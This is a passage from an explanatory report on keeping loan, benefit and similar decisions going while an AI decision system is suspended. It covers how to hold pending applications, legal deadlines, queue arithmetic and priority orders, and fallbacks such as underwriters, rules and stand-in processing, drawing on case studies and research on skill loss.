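9. Account for every case. With 655 cases in progress and, say, two payments awaiting confirmation, the lender should be able to give the status of all 657. If it can find only 656, someone has to look for the missing one, which may be a payment that nobody has stopped.

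## How to hold pending applications

Once the breaker trips, about 50 new applications an hour go on hold instead of to the scoring step. The underwriters can decide two of every five, and the rest wait for a person or a working AI. Holding is usually the cautious choice, but waiting also harms people, and the law often limits how long a hold can last.

### The alternatives to a hold

The lender could avoid a queue by giving every undecided application the same result. Refusing everyone would turn away some 600 people a day whom the AI would ordinarily approve. An American lender would also struggle to explain the refusals. Under Regulation B, the federal rule on credit decisions, it must give specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. *Comment for 1002.9*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), says these reasons must accurately describe the factors the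 lender considered. A lender that refused applications without considering them would have no such factors to describe.

Approving everyone would give loans to the other 600. At $9,000 each, the lender would lend $5.4 million a day to people it normally refuses, and many of them would take on debts they couldn't repay. Approving everyone is easier to defend for a food benefit, because a week's payment to a family that turns out not to qualify is a small loss compared with leaving a qualifying family without food. The agency would need the legal power to pay provisionally, though, and it shouldn't demand the money back from people who did nothing wrong.

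A third possibility is to let applications lapse after a set time. Nobody has to write a refusal, but the applicants lose their place and get no reasons they could contest. Regulation B allows something like this only when the lender has approved the loan, both sides expected the applicant to ask about it, and the applicant hasn't asked within 30 days, so undecided applications don't qualify.

A hold makes every applicant wait, including those the lender will eventually refuse, who could have applied elsewhere sooner. It most harms people who need the money by a certain date. But the lender can still make the right decision in each case.

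### What to record

For each held application, the lender needs to keep the following:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time of receipt | It fixes the applicant's place in the queue |
| Completeness | If a payslip is missing, the applicant needs a letter before an underwriter can decide |
| Data snapshot | Engineers need the figures the AI would have used, and underwriters need the original documents |
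| Legal deadline | Two applications that arrive on the same day may fall due weeks apart |
| Urgency | A house purchase may collapse on a known date |
| AI score, if the AI had already produced one | Whoever reviews past decisions needs it, but it could mislead an underwriter |

An underwriter who sees a low score from a faulty AI may start looking for reasons to refuse. The same concern arose over UK visas. In 2015 the Home Office introduced a "streaming tool" that rated each application green, amber or red, using nationality among other data. The rating was meant only to set how closely staff examined an application. But according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), about 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones, and staff had to justify approving a red one to a more senior officer.

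The gap doesn't prove that the ratings swayed anyone, because a tool that correctly identified weak applications would also produce a gap. Still, inspectors warned in 2017 that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool" and that the Home Office's checks ignored the danger of confirmation bias (Neal, 2023, *An inspection of visit visa operations*).

The Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove took it to court. The Home Office kept deciding visas, and staff sorted applications by hand with four questions, such as whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of the applicant's yearly income. Applications with at least three favourable answers went to junior officers and the rest to more senior ones.

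The pandemic made this much easier. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) reports that government lawyers wrote that the low number of applications made it a good time to redesign the system. A lender that has to remove its system in an emergency can't wait for applications to fall. The redesign was due by the end of October 2020, but the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer scrutiny a year later, and Neal found an "interim" system still in use in 2023. According to *Visas* (Malhotra, 2024), a minister's answer to Parliament, the streaming tool's successor was still in use in October 2024, and neither used AI.

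The lender can avoid the same suspicion by storing old scores where underwriters can't see them. This also helps with refusal letters because, when a person makes the decision, the CFPB's commentary requires the stated reasons to come from what that person actually reviewed.

### Legal deadlines keep running

Putting an application on hold doesn't by itself pause a legal deadline. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, an American lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant that it has approved or refused the loan or is making a counteroffer. The section has no exception for a lender whose system is out of service. A letter explaining the delay doesn't meet the requirement, because the notice has to give a decision.

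If the applicant has left something out, the lender still has only 30 days to decide anyway or ask in writing for what is missing. Businesses with revenue above $1 million are entitled to an answer within a "reasonable time", and 30 days always counts as reasonable.

A lender probably can't treat applications as incomplete while its AI is out, even if the AI's score is part of the information it normally considers, because it makes that score itself from information it already has. The CFPB accepted a similar argument during the pandemic, but there the lender was waiting for an outside agency whose approval the loan guarantee required. Under *ECOA and Regulation B FAQs Related to the COVID-19 Emergency* (2020), the 30 days for a government-guaranteed business loan don't start until the Small Business Administration has issued a loan number or responded about the availability of funds. The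 CFPB also ruled out refusing those loans as "incomplete" while the agency's answer was missing, because applicants couldn't supply it themselves.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service requires states to get food benefits to eligible households within 30 days, or within seven for those in greatest need, who qualify for expedited service. NCDHHS's *FNS 420 Normal Application Processing* (2021), North Carolina's manual, measures compliance up to the day the household has a valid card and access to the money, so a decision on the last day may come too late. It doesn't accept a caseworker's delay as good cause. State of Colorado's *SNAP Processing Information* provides for a notice to the household after 30 days and prohibits denying an application because it has been pending for more than 60 days.

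In Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that serve many older Americans, a doctor often needs the insurer's approval before treating a patient. CMS (2024), the agency that runs Medicare, gave these insurers 72 hours to answer urgent requests and seven calendar days to answer others. The limits exclude requests for drugs and took effect on January 1, 2026 (Southwick, 2026, *Insurers must approve care more quickly, but providers seek lasting changes*).

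If the insurer misses its deadline, the January 2025 text of the regulation published by FindLaw treats the late answer as a refusal, which the patient can appeal. The text also lets the insurer take up to 14 more days in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the extension is in the patient's interest. An insurer could argue that losing its AI is an extraordinary circumstance, but it would find it harder to show that the delay is in the patient's interest.

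Elsewhere a missed deadline has the opposite effect. Article 13 of the EU's Services Directive (2006) covers permits for many service businesses, though not financial services. If the authority doesn't answer within the period it has set, the business generally gets its permit, unless the country has justified a different arrangement in the public interest. A city that held such applications while its AI was out of service could approve all of them without anyone reading them.

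### The lender's queue

Suppose a suspension lasts *D* days and the underwriters take applications in order of arrival. By the end they have decided 480*D* applications. At 1,200 a day, those are the ones that arrived in the first 0.4*D* days. The oldest undecided application has therefore waited

> longest wait = *D* × (1 − 480/1,200) = 0.6*D*

This reaches 30 days when *D* = 50. The backlog is then 720 × 50 = 36,000 applications. After the restart, 1,200 applications still arrive each day. If the AI and the underwriters together can decide 1,500 a day, the backlog shrinks by 300 a day and takes 120 days to clear. But nobody who applies during those 120 days waits longer than 30 days. Someone who applies on the last day of the suspension has 36,000 applications ahead of theirs and gets an answer after 24 days.

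In a full hold, where the underwriters decide nothing, the longest wait is *D*, so the lender reaches the limit on day 30. The backlog is again 36,000, because in first-come order the queue always consists of the latest arrivals. When the oldest application has waited 30 days, the queue contains 30 days of applications, however fast the staff work. If the underwriters do decide applications during the hold, the lender reaches the limit 20 days later.

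The lender can see the problem coming well before day 50. While the AI is out, someone who applies on day *t* has 720*t* applications ahead and will wait 1.5*t* days, so an applicant on day 20 will wait 30 days. The lender therefore has to act when the backlog reaches 14,400, because later applicants will get their answers too late unless the AI returns in time or the lender finds more staff.

These figures assume that the queue starts empty, every application is complete, nobody withdraws, and letters go out on the day of the decision. They also assume that the underwriters work every day and do nothing else. If they work five days out of seven, they average 343 decisions a day, and the lender reaches the limit on about day 42. If a fifth of applicants withdraw before anyone opens their file, the longest wait falls to 0.5*D* and the lender doesn't reach the limit until day 60.

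An insurer or agency whose staff can also decide 40% of applications would have much less time under the shorter limits:

| Legal limit | First missed deadline, staff working | First missed deadline, full hold |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Day 5 | Day 3 |
| 7 days | Day 12 | Day 7 |
| 30 days | Day 50 | Day 30 |

If a suspension lasted eighteen days, as Claude Fable 5's did, the lender's applicants would wait up to 10.8 days. That is within the limit for credit, but an insurer with the same wait would breach its seven-day limit.

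The same arithmetic applies to computer systems. *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that after an hour's outage, a system needs double its capacity for another hour to catch up. To clear the backlog from a 30-day full hold in 30 days, the lender would have to decide 2,400 applications a day.

Amazon also recommends watching the age of waiting items. One of its services measures this only at the first attempt to deliver a message, because offline devices would otherwise make the whole system look slow. The lender should likewise keep separate counts of files that no underwriter has opened and files waiting for an applicant's payslip.

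### Who goes first

First-come order is easy to explain, and if every application has the same time limit, no other order postpones the first missed deadline longer. It works badly when some limits are shorter. At a benefit agency with the lender's numbers, 240 of the 1,200 daily applications might come from households entitled to an answer within seven days, while the other 960 have a 30-day limit. In first-come order, the agency would start missing the seven-day limit on day 12.

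Deadline-first order means that staff always take the application that falls due soonest. They can meet every deadline until the work that has fallen due exceeds the work they could have done:

> 240 × (*t* − 7) + 960 × (*t* − 30) = 480*t*

This gives *t* ≈ 42 days, a month longer than first-come order allows. If staff instead always put urgent households first, those households get an answer within a day and the others start missing their limit on day 40.

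The agency first has to identify the urgent households. In Connecticut, the seven-day period for expedited service normally starts the day after a household applies, but if staff miss at first screening that the household qualifies, the period starts on the day they find out. An agency with a long queue would then have little legal incentive to look for these households. It should still screen every held application, because a family needs food just as soon even if staff miss that it qualifies.

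Deadlines are also a poor guide to need. A borrower who will lose a house purchase on Friday has the same 30-day limit at the lender as one who wants a new kitchen. Ordering applications by need would put the house buyer ahead, but the lender has to establish the need. If underwriters spent five minutes on this for each of the day's 1,200 applications, it would take 100 hours, in which they could have made 150 decisions. Asking applicants for a dated document, such as a purchase contract, and having other staff check the ones that come in would save underwriters that time.

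That favours people who know they can ask, so the lender has to tell everyone. The lender must also limit how many urgent cases go first. If 480 people a day qualified as urgent, nobody else would get an answer. Reserving 120 of the day's decisions for the oldest applications would keep the rest of the queue moving.

A team under pressure may also pick the easy files, since that raises the number of decisions. The Home Office's visa queues show how this could affect waiting times. After travel restrictions ended, applications far exceeded forecasts and recruitment lagged. Neal reports that the queue of non-complex applications had begun to recover by October 2022, while the complex ones took longer. Managers blamed demand, staffing and the difficulty of the cases rather than the 2020 suspension.

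Amazon often processes the newest items first, because its customers want fresh data and can wait for the old. If the lender did the same, 480 people a day would get an immediate answer and 720 would wait until the AI came back. The first of those waiting would miss the limit on day 30, and anyone who realized how the queue worked could reapply to get to the front.

Another of Amazon's methods is to move old work into a separate queue and deal with it after the current work. This is more tempting for the lender once it can no longer meet every deadline. Suppose the suspension lasts 60 days and the lender then decides 1,500 applications a day. In strict first-come order, 40,800 people get their answers up to six days late. The lender could instead set aside 720 of the 1,200 applications that fall due each day between day 50 and day 60, and return to them after the restart. Then only 7,200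 people get a late answer, but it comes 10 to 24 days late.

The total delay beyond the deadline is the same in both cases, 122,400 days. Setting files aside produces far fewer breaches of Regulation B, so a compliance officer may prefer it. But it concentrates the delay on people who did nothing to deserve it, and everyone else gets an answer on the last permitted day, which leaves no margin if an underwriter is sick. If the lender sets files aside, it should first ask for volunteers who can wait.

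### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go. This is a hold, because the car waits in the road until someone answers.

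The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that there were no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stayed at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though not all of these were at dark signals.

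SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The cars also obstructed firefighters at two fires, one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

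Waymo designed its cars' confirmation requests for its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they worked in smaller outages. In a large blackout, many cars send requests at once. A lender whose AI refers only uncertain cases to staff has the same weakness, because one bad data source can make many cases uncertain on the same afternoon.

The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. The lender should copy the alert. It can't copy the second change, which relies more on the automated system. Relying more on the system makes sense when the cars handle dark signals well, but not when the lender has just removed its AI for making bad decisions.

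The order of review should depend on which applications are holding up others, as well as on deadlines. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others during the blackout, so clearing the streets might require freeing particular cars first. Loans can depend on one another in the same way. If four families each need to sell a house to buy the next, one undecided mortgage can hold up all of them. An underwriter who sees this in the purchase documents should move that application up the queue.

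### Limiting new applications

Waymo stopped taking riders about 55 minutes after requests began to exceed what its staff could handle. The lender can also stop accepting applications. If it closes intake on day 20, with 14,400 in the queue, the underwriters can finish them all by day 50, just in time for the last applicants, even if the AI stays off. An earlier, less drastic limit would be safer. From day 10 the lender could accept only 480 applications a day, which would keep the queue at 7,200 and the wait at 15 days.

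Many of Amazon's systems reject new work when the backlog gets too large, but its retail business prefers to keep accepting orders and deal with the most urgent first. A lender has good reason to turn new applicants away, because they can try another lender, and that may be better than waiting a month for a refusal. A benefit agency should keep accepting applications, because claimants usually have nowhere else to go and the date of application may determine when their payments start.

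To avoid a rush, the lender shouldn't announce the closure in advance. It can also limit how many applications each mortgage broker may submit in a day, so that a broker who uploads 300 files at midnight doesn't take most of the next day's decisions. Amazon limits each customer's requests for the same reason.

### What to tell applicants

The lender should write to every affected applicant on the first day of the hold. An applicant with 7,200 files ahead needs to know that an answer will take about 15 days, that the original application date still counts, and that applying again won't help. The letter should also explain how to correct or withdraw the application and how to report an urgent need. If the estimate changes by more than a few days, the lender should write again.

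People who hear nothing tend to apply twice. If one in ten of the 36,000 did, the duplicates would take the whole underwriting team seven and a half days. The lender should match duplicates before anyone opens a file, and keep the earliest time of receipt and the newest information. Staff need to check uncertain matches, because the same person may want both a car loan and a mortgage.

Some applicants will have borrowed elsewhere. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* warns against working through old requests that the client has already abandoned. The lender can avoid this by texting each applicant a day before an underwriter is due to open the file, to ask whether they still want the loan. If the applicant says no, the lender doesn't have to send a decision, but it must keep the record. If the applicant doesn't reply, the application stays in the queue, because Regulation B requires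 an express withdrawal.

Even without duplicates, two underwriters may decide the same application. Amazon's queue software hands a task to another worker if the first doesn't finish within a set time, so when the system is slow, several workers can do the same task. An underwriter who decides 12 applications in an eight-hour day spends about 40 minutes on each. If the lender's software releases an application after 40 minutes, one that takes an hour will go to a second underwriter. The software should keep extending the time while the first underwriter is still working.

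### Old data and reopening auctions

Orders that wait through a stock exchange halt also go out of date, because traders placed them before they knew the latest news. So traders can change them before the reopening auction, in which the exchange looks for the single price at which the most shares can trade.

Suppose buyers want 300 shares at up to $52, another 200 at up to $51 and 400 at up to $50. Sellers offer 200 shares at $49 or more, 300 at $51 or more and 400 at $53 or more. At $51, buyers want 500 shares and sellers offer 500, so 500 can change hands. Only 200 could change hands at $50, and only 300 at $52. All the trades therefore take place at $51, even for a buyer who offered $52 before the halt.

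The lender can't clear its queue in one step like this, because applicants don't trade with one another and someone has to read each file. But it can give applicants the same chance to update what they submitted. An applicant who has changed jobs since applying should be able to say so without losing their place.

The lender should also replace credit reports that have become too old under its own rules, and keep the original snapshot. If the new report is worse, the underwriter should check whether the delay caused the decline. Someone who applied for a loan to pay off a credit card may have missed a card payment while waiting.

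Asking for a new payslip probably doesn't reset the 30-day clock, because the application was already complete and the old payslip went out of date in the lender's own queue. The lender should therefore request new documents a few days before an underwriter needs them. It should also order new credit reports in daily batches. If it replaced all 36,000 on the day of the restart, the last one used would be 24 days old.

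## Who or what decides while the AI is out

The waiting times calculated for the lender assume that all 40 underwriters start on the queue at once and that each properly decides 12 files a day. None of this is certain at a firm where an AI has been deciding every application. The lender can also fall back on fixed rules or another model, or offer customers less until the AI returns.

### Five fallbacks

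| Fallback | How soon it starts | What it can decide | When it shares the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Within an hour for people on shift, perhaps days for the whole team | Any application, up to 480 a day | If they work from the same wrong data |
| Fixed rules | Minutes, if already tested | Clear-cut cases | If the rules use the same wrong data |
| An earlier model | Minutes, if the lender has kept it in working order | All 1,200 a day | If the fault is in the data, or is older than the latest update |
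| Another provider's model | Minutes, if connected and tested on the lender's loans; otherwise weeks | All 1,200 a day | If the fault is in the data, or both providers depend on the same supplier |
| Reduced service | Minutes, to change the website | Only the products that remain | Depends on who or what decides those |

The choice should usually depend on the last column. For the income fault, another provider's model would do no better than a rollback, because it would receive the same monthly figures. An underwriter who opens the payslip would see the mistake. After a bad update, though, the earlier model can decide every application, so nobody has to wait.

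When the breaker trips, the lender often won't know the cause. It should therefore start by having underwriters decide as many applications as they can from original documents, and hold the rest. It should bring in an earlier model only when engineers have traced the fault to something that model doesn't use. The lender also has to keep testing the earlier model on current applications, because software left unused can fail when it is run again. Knight Capital's loss came from a function that had sat unused on its servers for nine years.

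Fixed rules can decide some applications. Suppose a rule approves loans under $5,000 for existing customers who have never missed a payment, and a quarter of applications qualify. The rule approves 300 a day and the other 900 go to the underwriters, so the queue grows by 420 a day instead of 720. The lender then reaches the 30-day legal limit on about day 64 instead of day 50. The income fault doesn't affect this rule because it uses the lender's own repayment records. The rule should never refuse anyone, because many good borrowers are new customers.

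A reduced service might offer only loans up to $3,000, which underwriters could perhaps assess in half the usual time. The team could then decide 960 applications a day, and if every applicant accepted the smaller loan, the queue would grow by only 240 a day. But a loan that small would be little help to someone who needs $9,000 for a car.

Another provider's model may be a less independent fallback than it looks. Shelby warns that when many firms build on the same few models, they share a dependency that no single firm can see. A failure at one supplier can also bring down many institutions that have nothing else in common. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured network disruptions that coincided with it at 759 of 2,232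 American hospitals. Two hospitals that had agreed to cover for each other could both have lost their systems that morning. The lender should ask a second provider which cloud company, data suppliers and security software it uses, and whether it has enough capacity to serve the lender if other customers need a replacement on the same day.

### Stand-in processing for card payments

Card networks have long offered banks a fallback called stand-in processing. When a bank's systems are down, the network approves or declines payments on its behalf, within limits set in advance. The shopper usually doesn't know that the bank didn't make the decision.

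According to Visa's *Downtime can be costly for banks and financial institutions. AI can help* (2023), traditional stand-in systems apply fixed rules to all of a bank's cards and decline many payments the bank would have approved. Visa sells an AI alternative, trained on cardholders' past activity, that imitates what the bank would have decided. The company reports that it can approve up to 50% more payments than the existing system, based on data from one American bank in early 2020. It also reports 95% average accuracy in a simulation on payments from late 2019.

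Accuracy here means agreement with the bank. If a bank approves 95% of payments, a system that approved everything would also agree with it 95% of the time, so the figure is hard to judge without knowing how often banks decline.

A stand-in AI that imitates the bank's decisions works well during a power cut, but it is a poor choice when wrong decisions by the bank are what tripped the breaker. If the stand-in had learned from a month of those decisions, it would repeat the fault. A lender that wants an AI stand-in should train it on which borrowers repaid, or at least on decisions from before the fault, and should give it its own circuit breaker.

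The preset limits are worth copying in any case. The lender might let its stand-in approve loans up to $2,000 and send everything else into the hold. A wrong approval would then cost at most $2,000, instead of the $9,000 at risk in the earlier examples.

### How much disruption is acceptable

Whether a fallback is good enough depends on how much disruption the institution can accept. British financial firms have to decide this in advance by setting impact tolerances, which specify the maximum length or extent of disruption. They must also show that they can stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The transition period for these rules ended in 2025.

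Shelby uses impact tolerances to sort AI systems by how much attention their fallbacks need. One axis of the resulting matrix is criticality, meaning how badly the service would suffer if the AI failed. The other is substitutability, which has three classes:

- Substitutable: the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- Degradable: the service could go back to manual work or fixed rules and stay within its impact tolerance.
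- Irreducible: no workable fallback exists, so losing the AI means losing the service.

The two axes together give four tiers:

| Tier | Profile | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High criticality, irreducible | Tell the board, get assurances from the provider, plan an exit, and work to make the AI replaceable |
| 2 | High criticality, degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse the change regularly |
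| 3 | Low criticality, irreducible | Contain it, and watch that nobody starts using it for something critical |
| 4 | Low criticality, substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces the fixed rules that monitor its payments with a machine-learning model. If the bank has scrapped the old rules, the model is in Tier 1, and the bank might be better off keeping a set of rules as a fallback. In another example, an AI assistant answers customers' questions while the bank still has a call centre that could take over. This assistant is in Tier 2, but it no longer belongs there if the bank cuts the call centre's staff because the assistant is doing well.

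The lender's AI is critical, but its tier depends on the tolerance the lender chooses. If every applicant must have an answer within 30 days, the underwriters can keep the lender within its tolerance until day 50, and the AI is in Tier 2. If nobody may wait more than three days, the lender breaches its tolerance after day 5. It could not stay within that tolerance through an eighteen-day suspension like that of Claude Fable 5, so the AI belongs in Tier 1. A manager who wanted less work could therefore choose a loose tolerance. Shelby acknowledges that the classification is qualitative and suggests a numerical score for the effort and time a replacement would take.

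The tolerance should cover mistakes as well as delays. Shelby makes this point about the AI, which can degrade without anyone noticing, but it applies equally to the fallback. If tired underwriters get one file in ten wrong, the lender may meet its 30-day limit and still do more harm than the AI did.

Shelby's main claim is that a fallback written into a plan is a control only if the firm also provides the people and systems it needs. Staff count as a fallback only if they are there, can still do the work without the AI, and do it often enough to keep the skill. Otherwise, the fallback is "fictional" and the AI is irreducible, regardless of what the firm has recorded. Galletti and Goldman raise the same doubt about banks in *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?* Banks' continuity plans list manual reviews and fallback queues, but many banks reduced their manual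 procedures when they reorganized the work around AI.

Suppose the lender's AI performs well for a year and the lender cuts its underwriters from 40 to 20. The plan still reads "underwriters take over", and daily business doesn't suffer. But the underwriters can now handle only 240 applications a day, so in a suspension the lender would reach the 30-day limit after 37 days instead of 50.

Staff numbers are easy to check, but it is harder to tell whether the staff can still do the work, and the evidence on this is mixed.

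### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

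The study can't show that the AI caused the fall of six percentage points in three months, which would be alarming if it did. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies nearly doubled. The later patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. The study also lacked data on how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy didn't fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed.

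A secondary result of the study also suggests a change in the patients. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had any AI. The difference isn't statistically significant after adjustment, but lost skill alone wouldn't easily explain it, since the doctors had the AI's help.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the published criticism and calls this field evidence "one contested observational study". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians.

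A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after the AI was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they had it, and after its removal. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference chance could easily produce. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but after adjustment, their results following its removal were no better or worse than at the start.

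The Norwegian result doesn't rule out some loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, but not one as steep as the Polish estimate. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would help in a long suspension, but not on the first morning after the circuit breaker trips, when the underwriters have had no time to readjust.

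Experiments outside medicine more closely resemble the first morning without the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen participants had an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, participants who had used the AI solved 57%, and those who never had it solved 74%. Some of that gap arose because the method of excluding weak participants left more of them in the AI group. A second experiment corrected this, and the gap narrowed to 71% against 77%.

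In the second experiment, most of the harm was among people who had asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two habits. But *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. How well people did without the AI depended more on how much of the reasoning they had kept doing themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

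These participants spent about fifteen minutes on school arithmetic, for the same pay whether they were right or wrong, while an underwriter has years of experience and a job to lose. The larger difficulty is that in all these studies, people kept doing the task with an AI's help. The lender's AI decides applications itself, so an underwriter may go months without making a decision that counts. Skill could fade faster in that case, but none of these studies tested it.

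The lender could test how the algorithm affects its underwriters' skill. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines this effect as the difference between how well people decide after the algorithm is taken away and how well they would have decided if they had never had it. Measuring it requires a comparison group, so the lender could pick half of its underwriters at random to keep deciding some live applications, then compare the two halves on the same set of files after six months.

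### Hospitals without their record systems

Hospital staff still treat patients every day after their hospital installs electronic records, so they are unlikely to have lost their medical skills when an outage tests the fallback. They still run into trouble during outages.

An intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London lost its record system for eight hours. According to an abstract in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019), the unit's continuity plan let staff switch to paper and keep the service going. But the hospital had no general plan, and the network was failing in patches, so it took longer to find out whether the network or the main server was at fault.

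At another English hospital, the pathology system was down for three weeks. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed 16 staff and found that they had relied mainly on their own workarounds, even though the hospital had formal guidance. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, but staff disagreed strongly about how close it had come to a serious incident.

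A fallback also removes checks that people don't think of as part of the AI. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* explains that when a laboratory's computers are down, staff copy more by hand and make more mistakes, while the electronic checks that would have caught them are off. Similarly, an underwriter working from a spreadsheet might type an income of $5,200 as $52,000, with no automated comparison against the credit report. The lender should keep such checks running separately from the AI, and compare the manual records with the main system when it returns.

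Work also slows down during an outage. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, cites a study in which patients exposed to an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital after surgery. If the lender's underwriters also took 10% longer over each file, they would decide about 436 a day, and the queue would grow by about 764 a day.

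Preparation seems to help. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* covers three Swedish emergency departments that lost the same record system. Workload rose substantially, but the effect on crowding varied, probably because some departments were better prepared than others.

Hospital cyberattacks harm some patients much more than others. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compiles 316 reported harms from 59 studies and Reddit posts. The patients most at risk were those who needed treatment within minutes or hours, such as people with strokes, and those who depend on digital systems and can get worse quickly, such as people with diabetes. More than half of the reports came from Reddit, so the count doesn't show how common such harms are. A benefit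 agency probably has claimants comparable to both groups, such as a family that has run out of food and a disabled claimant whose payment the software renews every month without staff review. Staff will notice the family because it phones, but to identify the claimants who depend on automatic renewal, the agency needs a list prepared before it suspends the software.

### The argument against having a fallback

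Some engineers think it is better to have no fallback. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, a 2019 essay by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never uses one in its software. A fallback is hard to test because engineers can't easily recreate the conditions in which it will run. It can sit unused for years with a fault in it, and by the time it runs, the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. It is also usually worse than the main system, since the company would otherwise use it all the time, and it takes over when something else has just gone wrong.

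Amazon learned this from an outage in about 2001. Its website had begun to show delivery times for every product, but the database that supplied them couldn't handle that many requests. Engineers therefore gave each web server a cache, a store of recent answers, so that it could query the database less often. If a cache failed, its server would query the database directly.

The arrangement worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped too, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no delivery times.

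The same thing could happen at the lender. Suppose underwriters fetch credit reports through a web portal that allows ten users at a time, and the collections team uses it too. Nobody notices the limit when three underwriters are working on manual files, but with 40, most of them can't work and neither can collections.

Amazon prefers to spend the effort on making the main system more reliable. That is good advice for a server that crashes, but it wouldn't help a lender whose provider has to withdraw a model on a government's orders. Amazon also often lets the calling software handle the error, which at the lender would mean telling applicants to go elsewhere. Many loan applicants could do that, but someone claiming benefits has nowhere else to apply. The lender could still use another of Amazon's methods, which is to send data to where it will be needed before anything fails. It can copy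 every applicant's documents to the underwriters' own software at intake, so that they don't depend on the AI's servers to open a payslip.

The essay accepts that people sometimes need fallbacks. When an airport's display boards fail, staff have to write flight times on whiteboards, however badly that works, because passengers still need to find their gates. For software that needs a fallback, Amazon recommends running the fallback all the time alongside the main system and using its answers in ordinary business. Engineers call this arrangement failover, and any fault in the fallback shows up on a normal day. A lender can do the same with human reviewers by sending them a fixed share of its applications every day.

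### What a 5% manual share costs and preserves

Suppose the lender sends 60 randomly chosen applications a day, 5% of the total, to underwriters instead of the AI. If each underwriter reviews 12 a day, the lender needs five underwriters. At $400 a day each, manual review costs $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. This is about $33 for each application reviewed manually, or $1.67 for each application the lender receives.

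The lender can avoid most of this cost because its underwriters already audit 200 of the AI's decisions a day. If the AI also scores the 60 manual files and the software hides those scores from the underwriters, the lender can compare the two decisions on each file and count the comparison as an audit. It then needs only 140 separate audits a day and no additional underwriters. It should track the two kinds of file separately at first, because people may be more cautious when their decision takes effect, and that would raise the overturn rate the breaker uses.

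The 60 applicants may still wait a day for an answer that others get in ten minutes. Over a year, that is 21,900 people. The lender should tell them immediately that a person will decide their application and when, and should move anyone with an urgent deadline to the front of the queue.

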